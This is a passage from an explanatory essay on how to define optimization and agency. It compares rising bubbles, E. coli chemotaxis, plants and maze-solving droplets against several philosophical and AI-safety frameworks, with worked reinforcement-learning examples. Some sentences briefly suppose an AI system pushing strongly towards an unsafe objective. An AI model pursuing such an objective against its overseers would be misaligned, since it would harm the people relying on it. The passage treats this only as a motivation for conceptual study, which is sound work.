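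The ranking also depends on which disturbances are in the table. Adding bleach, antibiotics and near-boiling water would put the bubble ahead of the bacterium, while adding more kinds of barrier would put the bubble behind. *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, a set of working notes on measuring optimization, similarly concludes from the mathematics that there may be no single intuitive measure of robustness, because a system can be disturbed along many dimensions whose units are not comparable. The notes suggest averaging over the disturbances a system is likely to meet. This would make the measure less arbitrary, but a bubble in an ordinary pan would score very well because it meets almost nothing that could stop it.

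An observer can even enlarge the basin without changing the system. Another commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that one can add variables to the description of any system and stipulate that they always return to zero. Each extra variable enlarges the set of starting points but not the target set.

### Giving a bacterium a new target

Retargetability separates the bubble from the bacterium much more clearly. Making an air bubble sink would require attaching roughly 800 times the weight of the air inside it, since water is about that much denser than air. Detergent slows the bubble but does not change where it is going.

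Adding two amino acids to a receptor can make *E. coli* swim away from a substance that normally attracts it. In *Inverted signaling by bacterial chemotaxis receptors*, Bi, Jin and Sourjik (2018) altered Tar, the receptor with which the cell detects the attractant aspartate. Tar is a chain of 553 amino acids that passes through the cell membrane. They lengthened one of the segments inside the membrane and put the altered receptor into cells that had no other chemotaxis receptors. With one extra amino acid, the signalling pathway still responded to a close chemical relative of aspartate as an attractant, but with two it responded to the same substance as a repellent, and the cells swam down the gradient.

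The reversal appears to depend on the segment's length. Adding two amino acids of a different type also reversed the response, while replacing two existing ones did not. Simulations suggested that binding normally stiffens the part of the receptor just inside the cell, but loosens it in the lengthened version. This would send the opposite signal to CheA, the enzyme that passes it on towards the motors.

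The altered cells did not meet Flint's criterion that the new system be as robust as the old one. The normal receptor produced half of its full effect on CheA at a concentration of 0.42 micromoles per litre. The receptor with two extra amino acids needed about 100 micromoles per litre, some 240 times as much. With three extra amino acids, the response was still reversed, and the receptor needed 19 micromoles per litre.

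Other researchers have given bacteria new targets. *Bacterial transmembrane signalling systems and their engineering for biosensing* explains that chemotaxis receptors have a highly variable outer part that binds chemicals and a much more uniform inner part that passes on the signal. Engineers can therefore join the outer part of one species' receptor to the inner part of another's. *The dCache Domain of the Chemoreceptor Tlp1 in Campylobacter jejuni* used this method to find out which chemicals a receptor from a food-poisoning bacterium detects, by joining it to *E. coli*'s Tar. *Systematic mapping of chemoreceptor specificities for Pseudomonas aeruginosa* extended the method to 18 receptors from another species, and used three ways of joining the parts to improve the chance that each hybrid would work.

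In 2007, Shana Topp and Justin Gallivan redirected *E. coli* towards a new chemical without altering its receptors. Gallivan told Chemistry World that altered receptors still have to fit into the membrane, and that it is difficult to make them detect something unrelated to their natural targets. He and Topp instead started with cells that lacked CheZ, the enzyme that removes phosphate from CheY and so lets a cell run. Without it, the cells tumbled constantly and could not travel in any direction. Topp and Gallivan gave them a new copy of the gene controlled by a riboswitch, a piece of RNA that blocks production of the protein until a particular small molecule binds to it, in this case the asthma drug theophylline. According to *Emerging applications of riboswitches*, the reprogrammed cells moved up gradients of theophylline and gathered where it was most concentrated, which natural *E. coli*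 cannot do.

Unlike normal cells, these cells can't detect whether their current run is taking them the right way, because theophylline changes their CheZ levels too slowly. *A platform of genetically engineered bacteria as vehicles for localized delivery* calls this kind of guidance "pseudotaxis". The researchers also tried the opposite approach, using nitric oxide to make normal cells produce extra CheY so that they would tumble more and stay near the source. The cells slowed down at first but recovered fully within 90 minutes, probably because their own CheZ compensated. This looks like the conflict that Krakovna and Kumar suspected, since the cells' ability to absorb a disturbance also helped them resist a new target.

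The new target does not have to be good for the cell. *Engineering bacterial motility towards hydrogen-peroxide* used the CheZ method to guide *E. coli* towards hydrogen peroxide, which marks wounds, so the bacteria could be useful for delivering treatments. The paper acknowledges that hydrogen peroxide is toxic to the bacteria at high concentrations and might damage them when they arrive.

By this measure the bacterium is also easier to retarget than Flint's tree, since it has only one cell to edit. But how easy an organism is to retarget depends partly on when someone tries to change it. The tree was once a single cell too, and an edit made then would have reached every cell descended from it.

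### Persistence, plasticity and the ball in a bowl

Philosophers had worked on similar definitions long before Flint. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the approach to Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, for whom goal-directed systems are characterized by persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding such a path from many starting points. A ball rolling around in a bowl has both properties, which are close to what Flint requires.

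Nagel did not want to call the ball goal-directed, so he added a requirement about internal organization. The system must have several parts that respond to changes in one another to correct deviations from the goal. A homing torpedo qualifies, because when the sound of the target ship reaches it from a new angle, its parts act together to turn the rudder. *E. coli* also qualifies, unlike the bubble, because its receptors, CheA and the enzymes that tag the receptors all adjust to one another. But the main attraction of a purely behavioural definition is that an observer can apply it without knowing how a system works, and this is lost when the definition includes Nagel's requirement.

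Daniel McShea's field theory instead explains goal-directedness by something outside the system. According to McShea, goal-directed things move within a larger "field" that directs them back whenever they stray, such as the sugar gradient around a bacterium or the wall a person feels along to find a light switch in the dark. A thing can correct its course from almost anywhere because the field guides it wherever it goes. McShea accepts that, on this theory, a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only slightly.

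Lee and McShea turned persistence and plasticity into numbers. If *G* of an entity's *N* moves bring it closer to the goal, and a randomly moving entity would get closer in a fraction *R* of its moves, then

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 for an entity that never moves the wrong way. *E. coli* were recorded in a narrow channel with an attractant at one end, and each cell's position was checked every half second. Over most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04. Random movement would be in the right direction half the time (*R* = 0.5), so only about 52% of the cells' moves were in the right direction.

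Plasticity is based on how quickly the length of an entity's path increases with its starting distance from the goal. It equals 1 for an entity that always goes straight there. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. A person who used one fingertip to look for a heat source hidden under a metal plate scored only 0.18, although their persistence was mostly higher than the bacteria's. Lee and McShea give the comparison little weight because the tasks were so different. The bacterial figures include only cells that reached the finishing line while the camera was recording. Lee and McShea expect this to cause little bias, but cells that took long detours are the most likely to be missing.

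A one-millimetre bubble in still water would move upwards in every half-second interval, so its persistence would be 1, or 25 times the bacterium's. But *R* is supposed to include the effects of any forces that the measurer wants to discount. If buoyancy is one of them, *R* is also 1 and persistence is undefined. So the result depends on whether the measurer has already decided that buoyancy is the bubble's guiding field or an outside force that pushes it. Lee and McShea intend their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not as a way to decide which systems are.

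### Attractors and one-step answers

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that Flint had mostly restated the mathematical idea of an attractor. The reviewer considered the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system still in its basin after a disturbance will reach its target by definition. This seems right if the description of the system includes everything that might change, such as the shape of the ball and whether there is a lid. Krakovna and Kumar's version supports the point, since it treats disturbances as part of the starting board and has no separate clause for them.

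Flint acknowledges the connection with attractors, so the objection is mainly about how much the definition achieves. The reviewer argued that it lacks learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning condition, the reviewer argued, a theory of dangerous optimization would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from AI.

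The definition also has trouble with optimization that happens in a single step. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)², a program can follow the slope downhill, as in Flint's example, or it can use algebra. The slope, 2(x − 3), is zero when *x* is 3, so the program prints 3. The algebraic method doesn't make a series of guesses, so no one can disturb a guess and watch the program recover. A commenter asked why this method should not count as optimization.

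The whole computer can be described as moving from a large basin to a small target set, because the memory location for the answer may contain anything at the start and always contains 3 at the end. But this is equally true of a program that prints 3 without calculating anything. To distinguish the two programs, an observer would have to change the problem and see whether the answer changes appropriately, which is closer to a test of retargetability than of robustness.

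### Droplets that solve mazes

An oil droplet poses a harder problem than the bubble, because it can get around obstacles. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) placed droplets of mineral oil mixed with a weak acid at the entrance of small mazes filled with liquid. A block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit made the liquid more acidic towards that end. The droplets propelled themselves through the maze to the acid and found the shortest path.

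A droplet releases a weak acid that affects surface tension, and the effect depends on how acidic the surrounding liquid is. Surface tension therefore differs from one side of the droplet to the other, which sets up convective flows that push it along. The droplet has no sensor separate from the mechanism that moves it. Unlike *E. coli*, it does not compare the present with the past, and it has no representation of the maze.

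To get through the maze, a droplet only has to follow the acid gradient, which leads around every corner because acid spreads along the corridors and not through the walls. A bubble under a level lid has no such gradient to follow, since buoyancy presses it straight against the lid. Whether a system gets trapped or finds a way around can therefore depend partly on the field, as McShea would expect. This also makes the lid a weaker test of the bacterium, since sugar diffusing around a barrier forms a gradient that the bacterium can follow.

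Defenders of the robustness view can accept that the droplet is a weak optimizing system. Flint describes a continuous range from the ball in the valley, which withstands few disturbances, to the ball with a robot, which withstands many. Lee and McShea likewise treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. On this view, it is not a problem that bubbles and droplets qualify, provided that they score lower than bacteria and plants.

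How a droplet's robustness compares with a bacterium's depends on which disturbances are included, and in a maze with a good gradient the droplet may do as well. The two differ more clearly in how easily they can be retargeted. Making the droplet move towards something other than acid would probably require changing its composition throughout, whereas a bacterium has a small, separate part that determines what it approaches, and an engineer can replace that part without changing the motors.

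## Agency as a world model plus search

Other definitions classify a system by how it chooses its actions, whether or not it reaches its goal. Under the most demanding of these, an agent has a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the results of several possible actions, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A chess program does this, and so does a driver who plans a route on a street map. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that a thermostat, by contrast, will run the heating indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, because it doesn't predict what the heating should do to the room or search for something else to try.

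### The strict definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. The definition depends on the algorithm the system physically runs, so two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer had already done the search for a way to keep water in.

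The bubble, the bacterium and the shoot all fail too. The bubble has neither options nor an objective. In *E. coli*, the nearest thing to a score is the activity of CheA, the enzyme attached to the receptors, which falls when conditions improve, but the cell has no set of possible headings to score. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants are not "trying" to achieve anything and merely follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance.

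They also offer a simple model of when it pays for a system to search. Suppose that evolution, or an engineer's training program, can do *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies that remain. The environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Evolution can spend all its bits on tuning a policy for each situation, or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building an organism that does *x* bits of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

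(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and 200 of them are needed to make an organism capable of 10 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits if the organism doesn't search and 90 if it does. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 18 with it, so searching is worthwhile. On this account, plants have simple policies because evolution can tune them only a little for each kind of situation, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in each situation as it arises.

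The model depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. But a plant shoot follows one rule, bending towards the light, which works in rooms with many different arrangements of windows and requires no search.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They are ultimately concerned with systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Their main natural example of an optimizer is a human, whose brain they describe as storing an objective function. The brain probably doesn't contain an explicit objective the way a chess program contains a scoring rule. If it doesn't, a literal reading of the definition excludes people as well as plants.

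### Proposing, promoting and acting

Oliver Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* (2022) uses a looser account, which divides a decision into three steps. The system first proposes one or more candidates based on its current state, possibly with some randomness. It then promotes candidates by giving each one a weight, based on the state and the set of candidates. Finally, it acts in the world based on the weighted candidates. It may carry out the top candidate, as when a parliament votes for one plan, or shift the balance among many, as when natural selection makes some genes more common. The system does not have to write down the candidates or weights, and a single physical event can perform more than one step.

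A reaction is the special case with exactly one candidate. Sourbut's examples include the snap of a Venus flytrap and the switching of a thermostat. Even a rock reacts in this sense, since it always has one candidate, so the useful distinction is between reactions and deliberation, which weighs two or more candidates.

Sourbut treats control as deliberation that repeats because acting leaves the system able to do the same thing again. A thermostat that has switched on the heating can do so again later, whereas iron that has rusted can't rust again. Control can therefore consist of repeated reactions, without the system ever weighing alternatives.

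In the LessWrong exchange about bubbles and bacteria, Sourbut commented that the bacterium deliberates, but considered the bubble a repeated reaction. As long as the bubble is under water at a suitable temperature and pressure, it stays a bubble and keeps rising, but it never has a second option. *Deliberation Everywhere* is more cautious about bacteria than Sourbut's comment. It lists many movements of single-celled organisms as reactions and mentions bacteria in a footnote as a possible exception.

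Sourbut is more confident about climbing plants. Their sweeping shoots and tendrils serve as proposals for routes, contact with a support or better light serves as evaluation, and the plant promotes the good routes by growing, grasping or coiling. Moss spreading up a tree trunk carries out a similar search much more slowly, which Sourbut attributes largely to the quality of its proposals. A climber's shoots tend upwards and towards light, so they seldom double back, while moss spreads almost at random.

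A single tendril fits this description less well than a whole plant. A tendril coils around the first adequate support it touches, without comparing it with others. A plant with several shoots can try several routes at once and grow further along those that succeed, which is closer to weighing candidates. Neither description fits a seedling bending towards a window very well. In the model of bending by Bastien and colleagues, the angle and curvature at each point on the stem determine a single rate of bending. This is a reaction by Sourbut's definition, so "plants deliberate" may be true of a vine looking for a support and false of the seedling.

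The commenter who required planning over internal representations for agency disagreed with Sourbut about the bacterium because they differed on whether an organism has to represent an option before trying it. Sourbut holds that trying the option can count as evaluating it.

An animal can have a nervous system without being able to plan. *The Road to Wanting* gives the example of a digger wasp studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre did this some forty times, and the wasp responded the same way each time. In another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions, but even this wasp may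 have followed a fixed rule about when to skip a step. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the change from reflexes to planning is gradual, since even a little planning would help an animal survive. If they are right, the second commenter's boundary is blurred even among animals.

### Whether tumbling is search

Sourbut's verdict on *E. coli* is easiest to assess by following one cell. The cell faces one way at a time and can either keep swimming that way or tumble. It can't compare two headings directly, because it has to abandon one to try the other, and it can't choose which heading a tumble will give it.

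Over a minute or so, the bacterium's movement looks like search. It tumbles into dozens of headings, tests them by swimming, and swims longer along the good ones. The cell never holds a list of headings, but Sourbut treats natural selection as the standard example of deliberation even though it has no list of organisms. Anyone who accepts that example can't exclude the bacterium merely because it evaluates a heading by swimming along it.

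The case that a bacterium deliberates is weaker at any single moment. Sourbut says that a parliament voting on one motion has two proposals, to pass it or not, and by the same reasoning a bacterium always has two, to continue or to tumble. But a thermostat also has two, heating on and heating off, and Sourbut calls it a reaction because it doesn't consider alternatives. To count as deliberating, the bacterium would have to evaluate both options. It has a single signal, the amount of CheY carrying phosphate, which sets the chance that a motor will reverse, and nothing in the cell separately estimates how good a tumble would be.

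Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* counts a neural network that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions as deliberating in a very basic way. If the list has only two actions, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, as in *E. coli*. If such a network counts as deliberating, the bacterium should too, and it is then hard to see why a thermostat would not.

The cell also evaluates each heading imprecisely. *E. coli* compares the average concentration over the past second with the average over the three seconds before that, and those four seconds often include several runs. Suppose a cell swims steadily up a gradient for several seconds, tumbles, and then swims sideways for one second at constant concentration. If the cell weights every moment within each period equally, the difference between the two averages is still three quarters of what it would be if the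 cell had kept climbing. The cell therefore tends to prolong a useless run because the previous one was good.

A good search also retains what it has found, and *E. coli* keeps some of its old heading when it tumbles. If each tumble gave a completely random heading, as in the simplest description of *E. coli*, the cell would discard every good heading and the average turn would be 90 degrees. Berg and Brown's 1972 study found an average of 68 degrees, and *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* (2015), which followed 2,551 cells of the same strain, found 57. The cell therefore mostly tries headings near its current one, as many search programs try small changes to their current best answer.

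The size of the turn may even depend on whether the last run led towards the attractant. Nakai, Ando and Goto (2021), in *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, tracked 23 cells of *Salmonella* around the tip of a fine glass tube filled with an attractant. The cells tended to turn less after runs towards the tip than after runs away from it, when almost any angle was equally likely. The likely reason is that a rising concentration makes each motor less likely to reverse, so fewer filaments leave the bundle during a tumble and the cell swings round less. In a simulation, this bias alone kept cells about as close to the source as longer runs up the gradient alone did.

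The evidence for *E. coli* is less consistent. *Inferring the Chemotactic Strategy of P. putida and E. coli* (2017) found that the cells made smaller turns when swimming up the gradient early in an experiment, but not later. In the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, *Dual chemotaxis strategy of bacteria in porous media* (2026) found a small bias in a soft gel and a negligible one in a slightly firmer gel. Where the bias exists, it strengthens the case for search, because the cell keeps more of a good heading than of a bad one, but the cell still can't evaluate a heading before swimming along it.

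Calling chemotaxis a search is reasonable if "search" means a series of physical trials, each of which affects how long the next lasts, but the word is misleading if it suggests that the cell considers several directions and picks the best.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train most neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Like Flint's program for finding the square root of two, it takes a small step downhill each time. Under Sourbut's definition, each step is a reaction because it has exactly one candidate. Natural selection deliberates under the same definition, because mutation produces many variants and differences in survival and reproduction promote some of them.

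Finding the lowest point of (x − 3)² from *x* = 1 illustrates the difference. Gradient descent calculates the slope there, −4, and moving downhill by a tenth of that produces a single candidate, 1.4. A crude imitation of natural selection might make four imperfect copies of the starting value, at 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, evaluate each, and keep the best, 1.5. A program modelled on *E. coli* would move a little in one direction, check whether the result had improved, and wait longer before turning if it had.

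The imitation of natural selection did slightly better here, but it needed four trials, two of which went the wrong way. With a million variables to adjust at once, random copies would improve very slowly, while the slope would still give a good direction in one step. Sourbut concludes that good proposals can fully make up for not comparing them. Whether a system deliberates is therefore a poor guide to how effectively it reaches a goal.

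A small change can also turn one method into the other. A program that tries two step sizes and keeps the better result has begun to deliberate, though it works almost as before. Sourbut also describes training as a whole as containing a weak deliberation between taking another step and stopping, in which "step again" is normally the default. *E. coli*'s choice between continuing and tumbling has much the same form.

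Under the right conditions, natural selection and gradient descent can produce the same results, because the effects of many tiny mutations add up to a movement along the slope. Sourbut speculates that ordinary chemical reactions might similarly consist of vast numbers of tiny deliberations. If so, whether something counts as a reaction depends on how closely an observer looks, and a bubble pushed upwards by countless molecular collisions might no longer be a clear example of a reaction.

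Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, classify learning algorithms such as gradient descent as optimizers because they search through possible settings of a network's weights. This doesn't strictly contradict Sourbut, who is judging a single step of gradient descent rather than the whole series. Natural selection fits their definition less easily. They treat evolution as an optimizer for the sake of an analogy, but their definition requires an explicit objective, and nothing in nature explicitly represents evolution's objective.

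### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates two activities that people call optimization. A selection process can generate any of its options, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A program that tests thousands of wing shapes in simulation is a selection process. A control process follows a single path, and each action affects which options are available next. A heat-seeking missile can correct its course, but it can't return to the launch pad and try a better one.

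The difference affects how an observer measures success. For the wing program, the observer can compare the chosen shape with shapes picked at random from the same set. For the missile, the observer has to decide what it would have done without guidance, and there may be no single correct answer. Lee and McShea's persistence measure has the same problem with the bubble, whose score depends on whether the baseline includes buoyancy.

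By these criteria, *E. coli* is a controller. The value of a heading depends on where earlier runs have taken the cell, and every run uses time and energy. Demski also classifies a gambler's choice among slot machines with fixed odds as control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull. He does so even though the problem resembles selection, in that earlier choices don't affect the machines and the gambler can try any of them at any time. A bacterium's trial runs matter in the same way as the gambler's pulls, because it feeds, or fails to feed, during them.

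Demski's examples range from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and they show how much a controller can do without internal selection. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting errors. A plant resembles a thermostat with many more sensors and ways of responding. Only the chess program generates many possible moves and evaluates each one. *E. coli* would belong somewhere near the thermostat and the plant, and the bubble near the bottle cap, although the bubble, unlike the cap, moves towards where it ends up.

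The strict definition of an optimizer applies only to the top of this ladder, and Demski objects that it leaves out powerful controllers. A plant can obtain light, water and minerals in difficult surroundings without searching in the sense the definition requires. Demski worries that an AI system could likewise push strongly towards a bad outcome without ever planning to. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests that even the outermost loop of human decision-making may be a control process.

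Hubinger and colleagues could defend leaving out controllers by arguing that a system that searches can find a good action in a situation its designer never anticipated. Humans, for example, build computers, although evolution shaped them for other purposes. They expect a searching system to keep pursuing its own objective in new surroundings, where fixed rules might stop working. The strength of this defence depends on how well controllers cope with novelty. A shoot will bend towards an electric lamp, which its ancestors never encountered, but it will do so even if the lamp is too weak to sustain it.

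Selection and control can also occur inside each other. A chess program controls the course of a single game by selecting among simulated moves. That selection needs some control too, because the program has limited time and must choose which moves to examine next. Evolution, a selection process, produced the controllers in *E. coli*. Demski therefore considers whether the terms distinguish ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, but admits to remaining somewhat confused about the issue.

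### Searching in the world and in a map

John Wentworth's *Search in Territory vs Search in Map* (2021) offers another way to divide the examples. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. One method is to put each rock on a balance, reject it if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. This is search in the territory, because it works directly on the rocks. The other method, search in a map, is to weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers.

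The two methods can use the same algorithm, but one runs it on the spreadsheet and the other on the rocks themselves. A map takes effort to make, but it can serve many purposes. The same spreadsheet would help someone who later wanted the lightest rock, or three rocks with a certain total weight. Searching in the territory lacks this benefit, but it avoids errors in the map. If nobody labelled the rocks, the balance method still works, whereas the spreadsheet user might pick the right number but be unable to find the rock.

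A commenter objected that a map is a physical thing too, so the two kinds of search differ only in where they store information. Another thought they differ in degree. A third pointed out that whoever makes a map has to guess what information will be useful, since a list of the rocks' weights doesn't help find the most beautiful one. These comments make the boundary less sharp, but a system with a suitable map can still evaluate an option without physically trying it.

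*E. coli* searches its actual surroundings rather than a model of them, since it has to swim in a direction to find out whether the concentration of an attractant rises that way. The methyl tags on its receptors record recent concentrations. Even if that record counts as a model, the cell can't use it to evaluate a heading it hasn't tried. A climbing plant likewise has to sweep a tendril through the air to find out whether there is a pole nearby.

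However, Wentworth's distinction does not exclude the bubble. *Search in Territory vs Search in Map* lists water flowing downhill, thermostats and heat-seeking missiles as optimization in the territory, and a rising bubble is much like water flowing downhill. Wentworth's category would need a further condition to separate the bubble from the bacterium, such as Sourbut's requirement of more than one proposal.

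Some biologists would not require a world model. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system, from a single cell upwards, searches a large range of possibilities. A bacterium could do well on this measure even if it searched only by swimming.

One test of whether a system searches a map is whether it can abandon a plan before trying it. A driver who knows the street map and hears that a bridge is closed can choose another road before leaving home, while one who has only memorized a list of turns has to go to the bridge and then try other streets. William James's frog, which explores until it finds the rim of the jar, may only be doing what the second driver does, so its escape is not evidence that it has a map.

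## Agency as learning from deferred reward

In the 2022 LessWrong exchange about bubbles and bacteria, one commenter proposed that an optimizer must at least be able to learn which of its outputs lead to deferred reward, meaning feedback that arrives some time after the action that earned it. A frog that escapes from William James's jar without a map might show this kind of learning by remembering which movements led to the air and escaping faster the next time. An organism that only reacts to its inputs would not qualify, and having a nervous system would not help if that nervous system never changed. The proposed test is whether a change of reward produces a change of strategy that lasts when the reward signal is absent.

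### Giving credit to earlier actions

When reward comes late, a learner faces the credit assignment problem: it has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward. Suppose a rat presses the left of two levers, which opens a door, then walks down a corridor and noses open a box of food. The rat finds the food when it opens the box, but it could not have reached the box without pressing the left lever.

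Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward by trial and error, has a standard solution. The program stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it calculates what Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives as the temporal-difference error:

δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

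Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the next action, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the estimate. Because the formula includes the value of the next action as well as the reward, an action that leads to a promising situation can gain value even if it brings no immediate reward. The program may even come to choose it over an action with a larger immediate reward.

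Many programs also keep an eligibility trace *e*(*s*, *a*), a fading record of which actions they took recently. At each step the program multiplies every trace by *γλ*, where *λ* is another number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current action. It then changes every estimate by

ΔQ(s, a) = α δ e(s, a)

where *α* sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the rat's estimates all start at zero, with *γ* = 1, *λ* = 0.5, *α* = 0.4 and a reward of 1 for the food. The first three actions bring no reward and lead to situations with an estimated value of zero, so the error is zero and no estimate changes. When the rat opens the box, the error is 1. By then the trace of the lever press, three steps earlier, has faded to 0.5³ = 0.125, so the value of pressing the left lever rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.125 = 0.05. The value of pressing the right lever is still zero, so a rat that chooses the lever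 with the higher value will press the left one next time.

| Action | Trace when the food arrives | Value after one trial | Trial on which its value would first rise without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left lever | 0.125 | 0.05 | Fourth |
| Go through door | 0.25 | 0.10 | Third |
| Walk down corridor | 0.5 | 0.20 | Second |
| Open box | 1 | 0.40 | First |

Without traces (*λ* = 0), the rat can still learn which lever to press, but the credit moves back by only one action per trial.

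### Changes that are not learning from reward

*E. coli* also keeps a fading record of the concentrations it met over the past few seconds, but not of what it did and what followed. Sensory adaptation resets the receptors regardless of how the cell has been swimming. Afterwards the cell still follows the same rule, tumbling less when attractant rises.

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. A snail that pulls into its shell when tapped does so less after many harmless taps. This change in behaviour may last a long time, but the taps caused it, and it would have happened whether or not withdrawing benefited the snail.

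Learning associations between stimuli comes closer to learning from deferred reward. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that regularly preceded food, so they had learned to predict a later reward. But the food came whether or not they salivated. A temporal-difference program that stores the values of situations instead of actions can also learn to predict rewards that it can do nothing to obtain. To test whether a dog learns from the consequences of its own outputs, an experimenter has to make the reward depend on them, for example by withholding the food whenever the dog salivates. If the dog does learn from them, it should then salivate less.

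### Making the reward worthless

The closest laboratory version of the commenter's test is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for a particular food. Later, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter gives it that food followed by an injection that makes it ill, until it no longer wants the food. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it now produces nothing. The experimenter compares the rat's lever pressing with that of a rat that fell ill after eating a different food.

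Pressing has had no results since the food lost its appeal, so if the first rat presses less, bad results from pressing can't be the reason. The rat must be combining what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food. Rats with moderate training did press less. In some experiments, rats with much more training kept pressing as if the food still appealed to them.

This test is too strict because it excludes some systems that learn from deferred reward. The temporal-difference program in the example has learned this way, but it would fail the test because the left lever's value would stay at 0.05 until the program pressed the lever again and received the result.

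The commenter's wording can be read leniently or strictly. On the lenient reading, the organism may learn its new strategy by experiencing the new reward, and only has to keep to it for a while after the experimenter switches the reward off. The program meets this condition because its estimates persist after the reward stops. On the strict reading, the organism must change its strategy before it has experienced the new reward as a result of acting. It would then need something that links pressing to that particular food, which is already a small world model, so this reading restores much of the definition that learning was supposed to replace.

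Some philosophers would want the strict reading. *Two kinds of purposive action* groups reflexes, learned responses to stimuli and some kinds of instrumental action (action learned as a means to a reward) together as behaviour that associations can explain. Purposive actions, by contrast, normally happen only when they fulfil the agent's purpose. The over-practised rat's behaviour would be closer to a reflex, even though the rat learned all of it.

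### Dretske's plant and bird

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in "Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (1999) that agency requires learning. In his view, "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer 2007, *Normativity without Artifice*), so a system that has thoughts and also does things is not necessarily an agent.

Dretske's example of behaviour that fails the condition is a plant, the scarlet gilia. Paige and Whitham report in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* that its flowers become lighter during the season as hummingbirds leave the area. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, and plants that change colour reproduce more successfully than those that don't. Botanists say that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objects that it would change colour whether or not this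 attracted any. Something inside the plant must track the season and trigger the change, but the plant has this mechanism because it helped the plant's ancestors, not because of anything that has happened to the plant itself.

In Dretske's theory, as Butlin sets it out, an internal state of a system must be correlated with a feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. The pellets put its visual system into a certain state, the bird pecks, and the pellet tastes good. After some repetitions, the visual state leads to pecking. This connection formed because the state indicated red pellets during the bird's own life. Dretske therefore says that the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it and that this belief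 explains why it pecks.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same one. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying because it only helps people who are already sure that plants aren't agents. Butlin suggests, without developing the argument, that autonomy might justify the requirement better, since a learner depends less on the information that went into making it.

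Another possible defence is that evolution has no goals for a plant to inherit. Bauer quotes James, who thought that an organ, considered physically, is neither useful nor harmful, and that survival comes into physiology only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future". Bauer rejects that conclusion and argues that organisms can literally have purposes without anyone intending them. But even if the gilia's colour change has a purpose, Dretske can reply that the plant's own experience did not help produce it.

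Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, learned to output "panda", for example, when its internal patterns indicated a panda. It meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, and its training corrected each answer separately. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to success over a series of interactions, for instance by making later rewards available.

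Dretske's bird gets its reward as soon as it eats, so the example does not show that the bird can learn to do one thing for the sake of another. A bird that learned to turn over leaves to find the pellets would show this. That difference is a reason for the LessWrong criterion to specify "deferred" reward.

### Acting differently if the world worked differently

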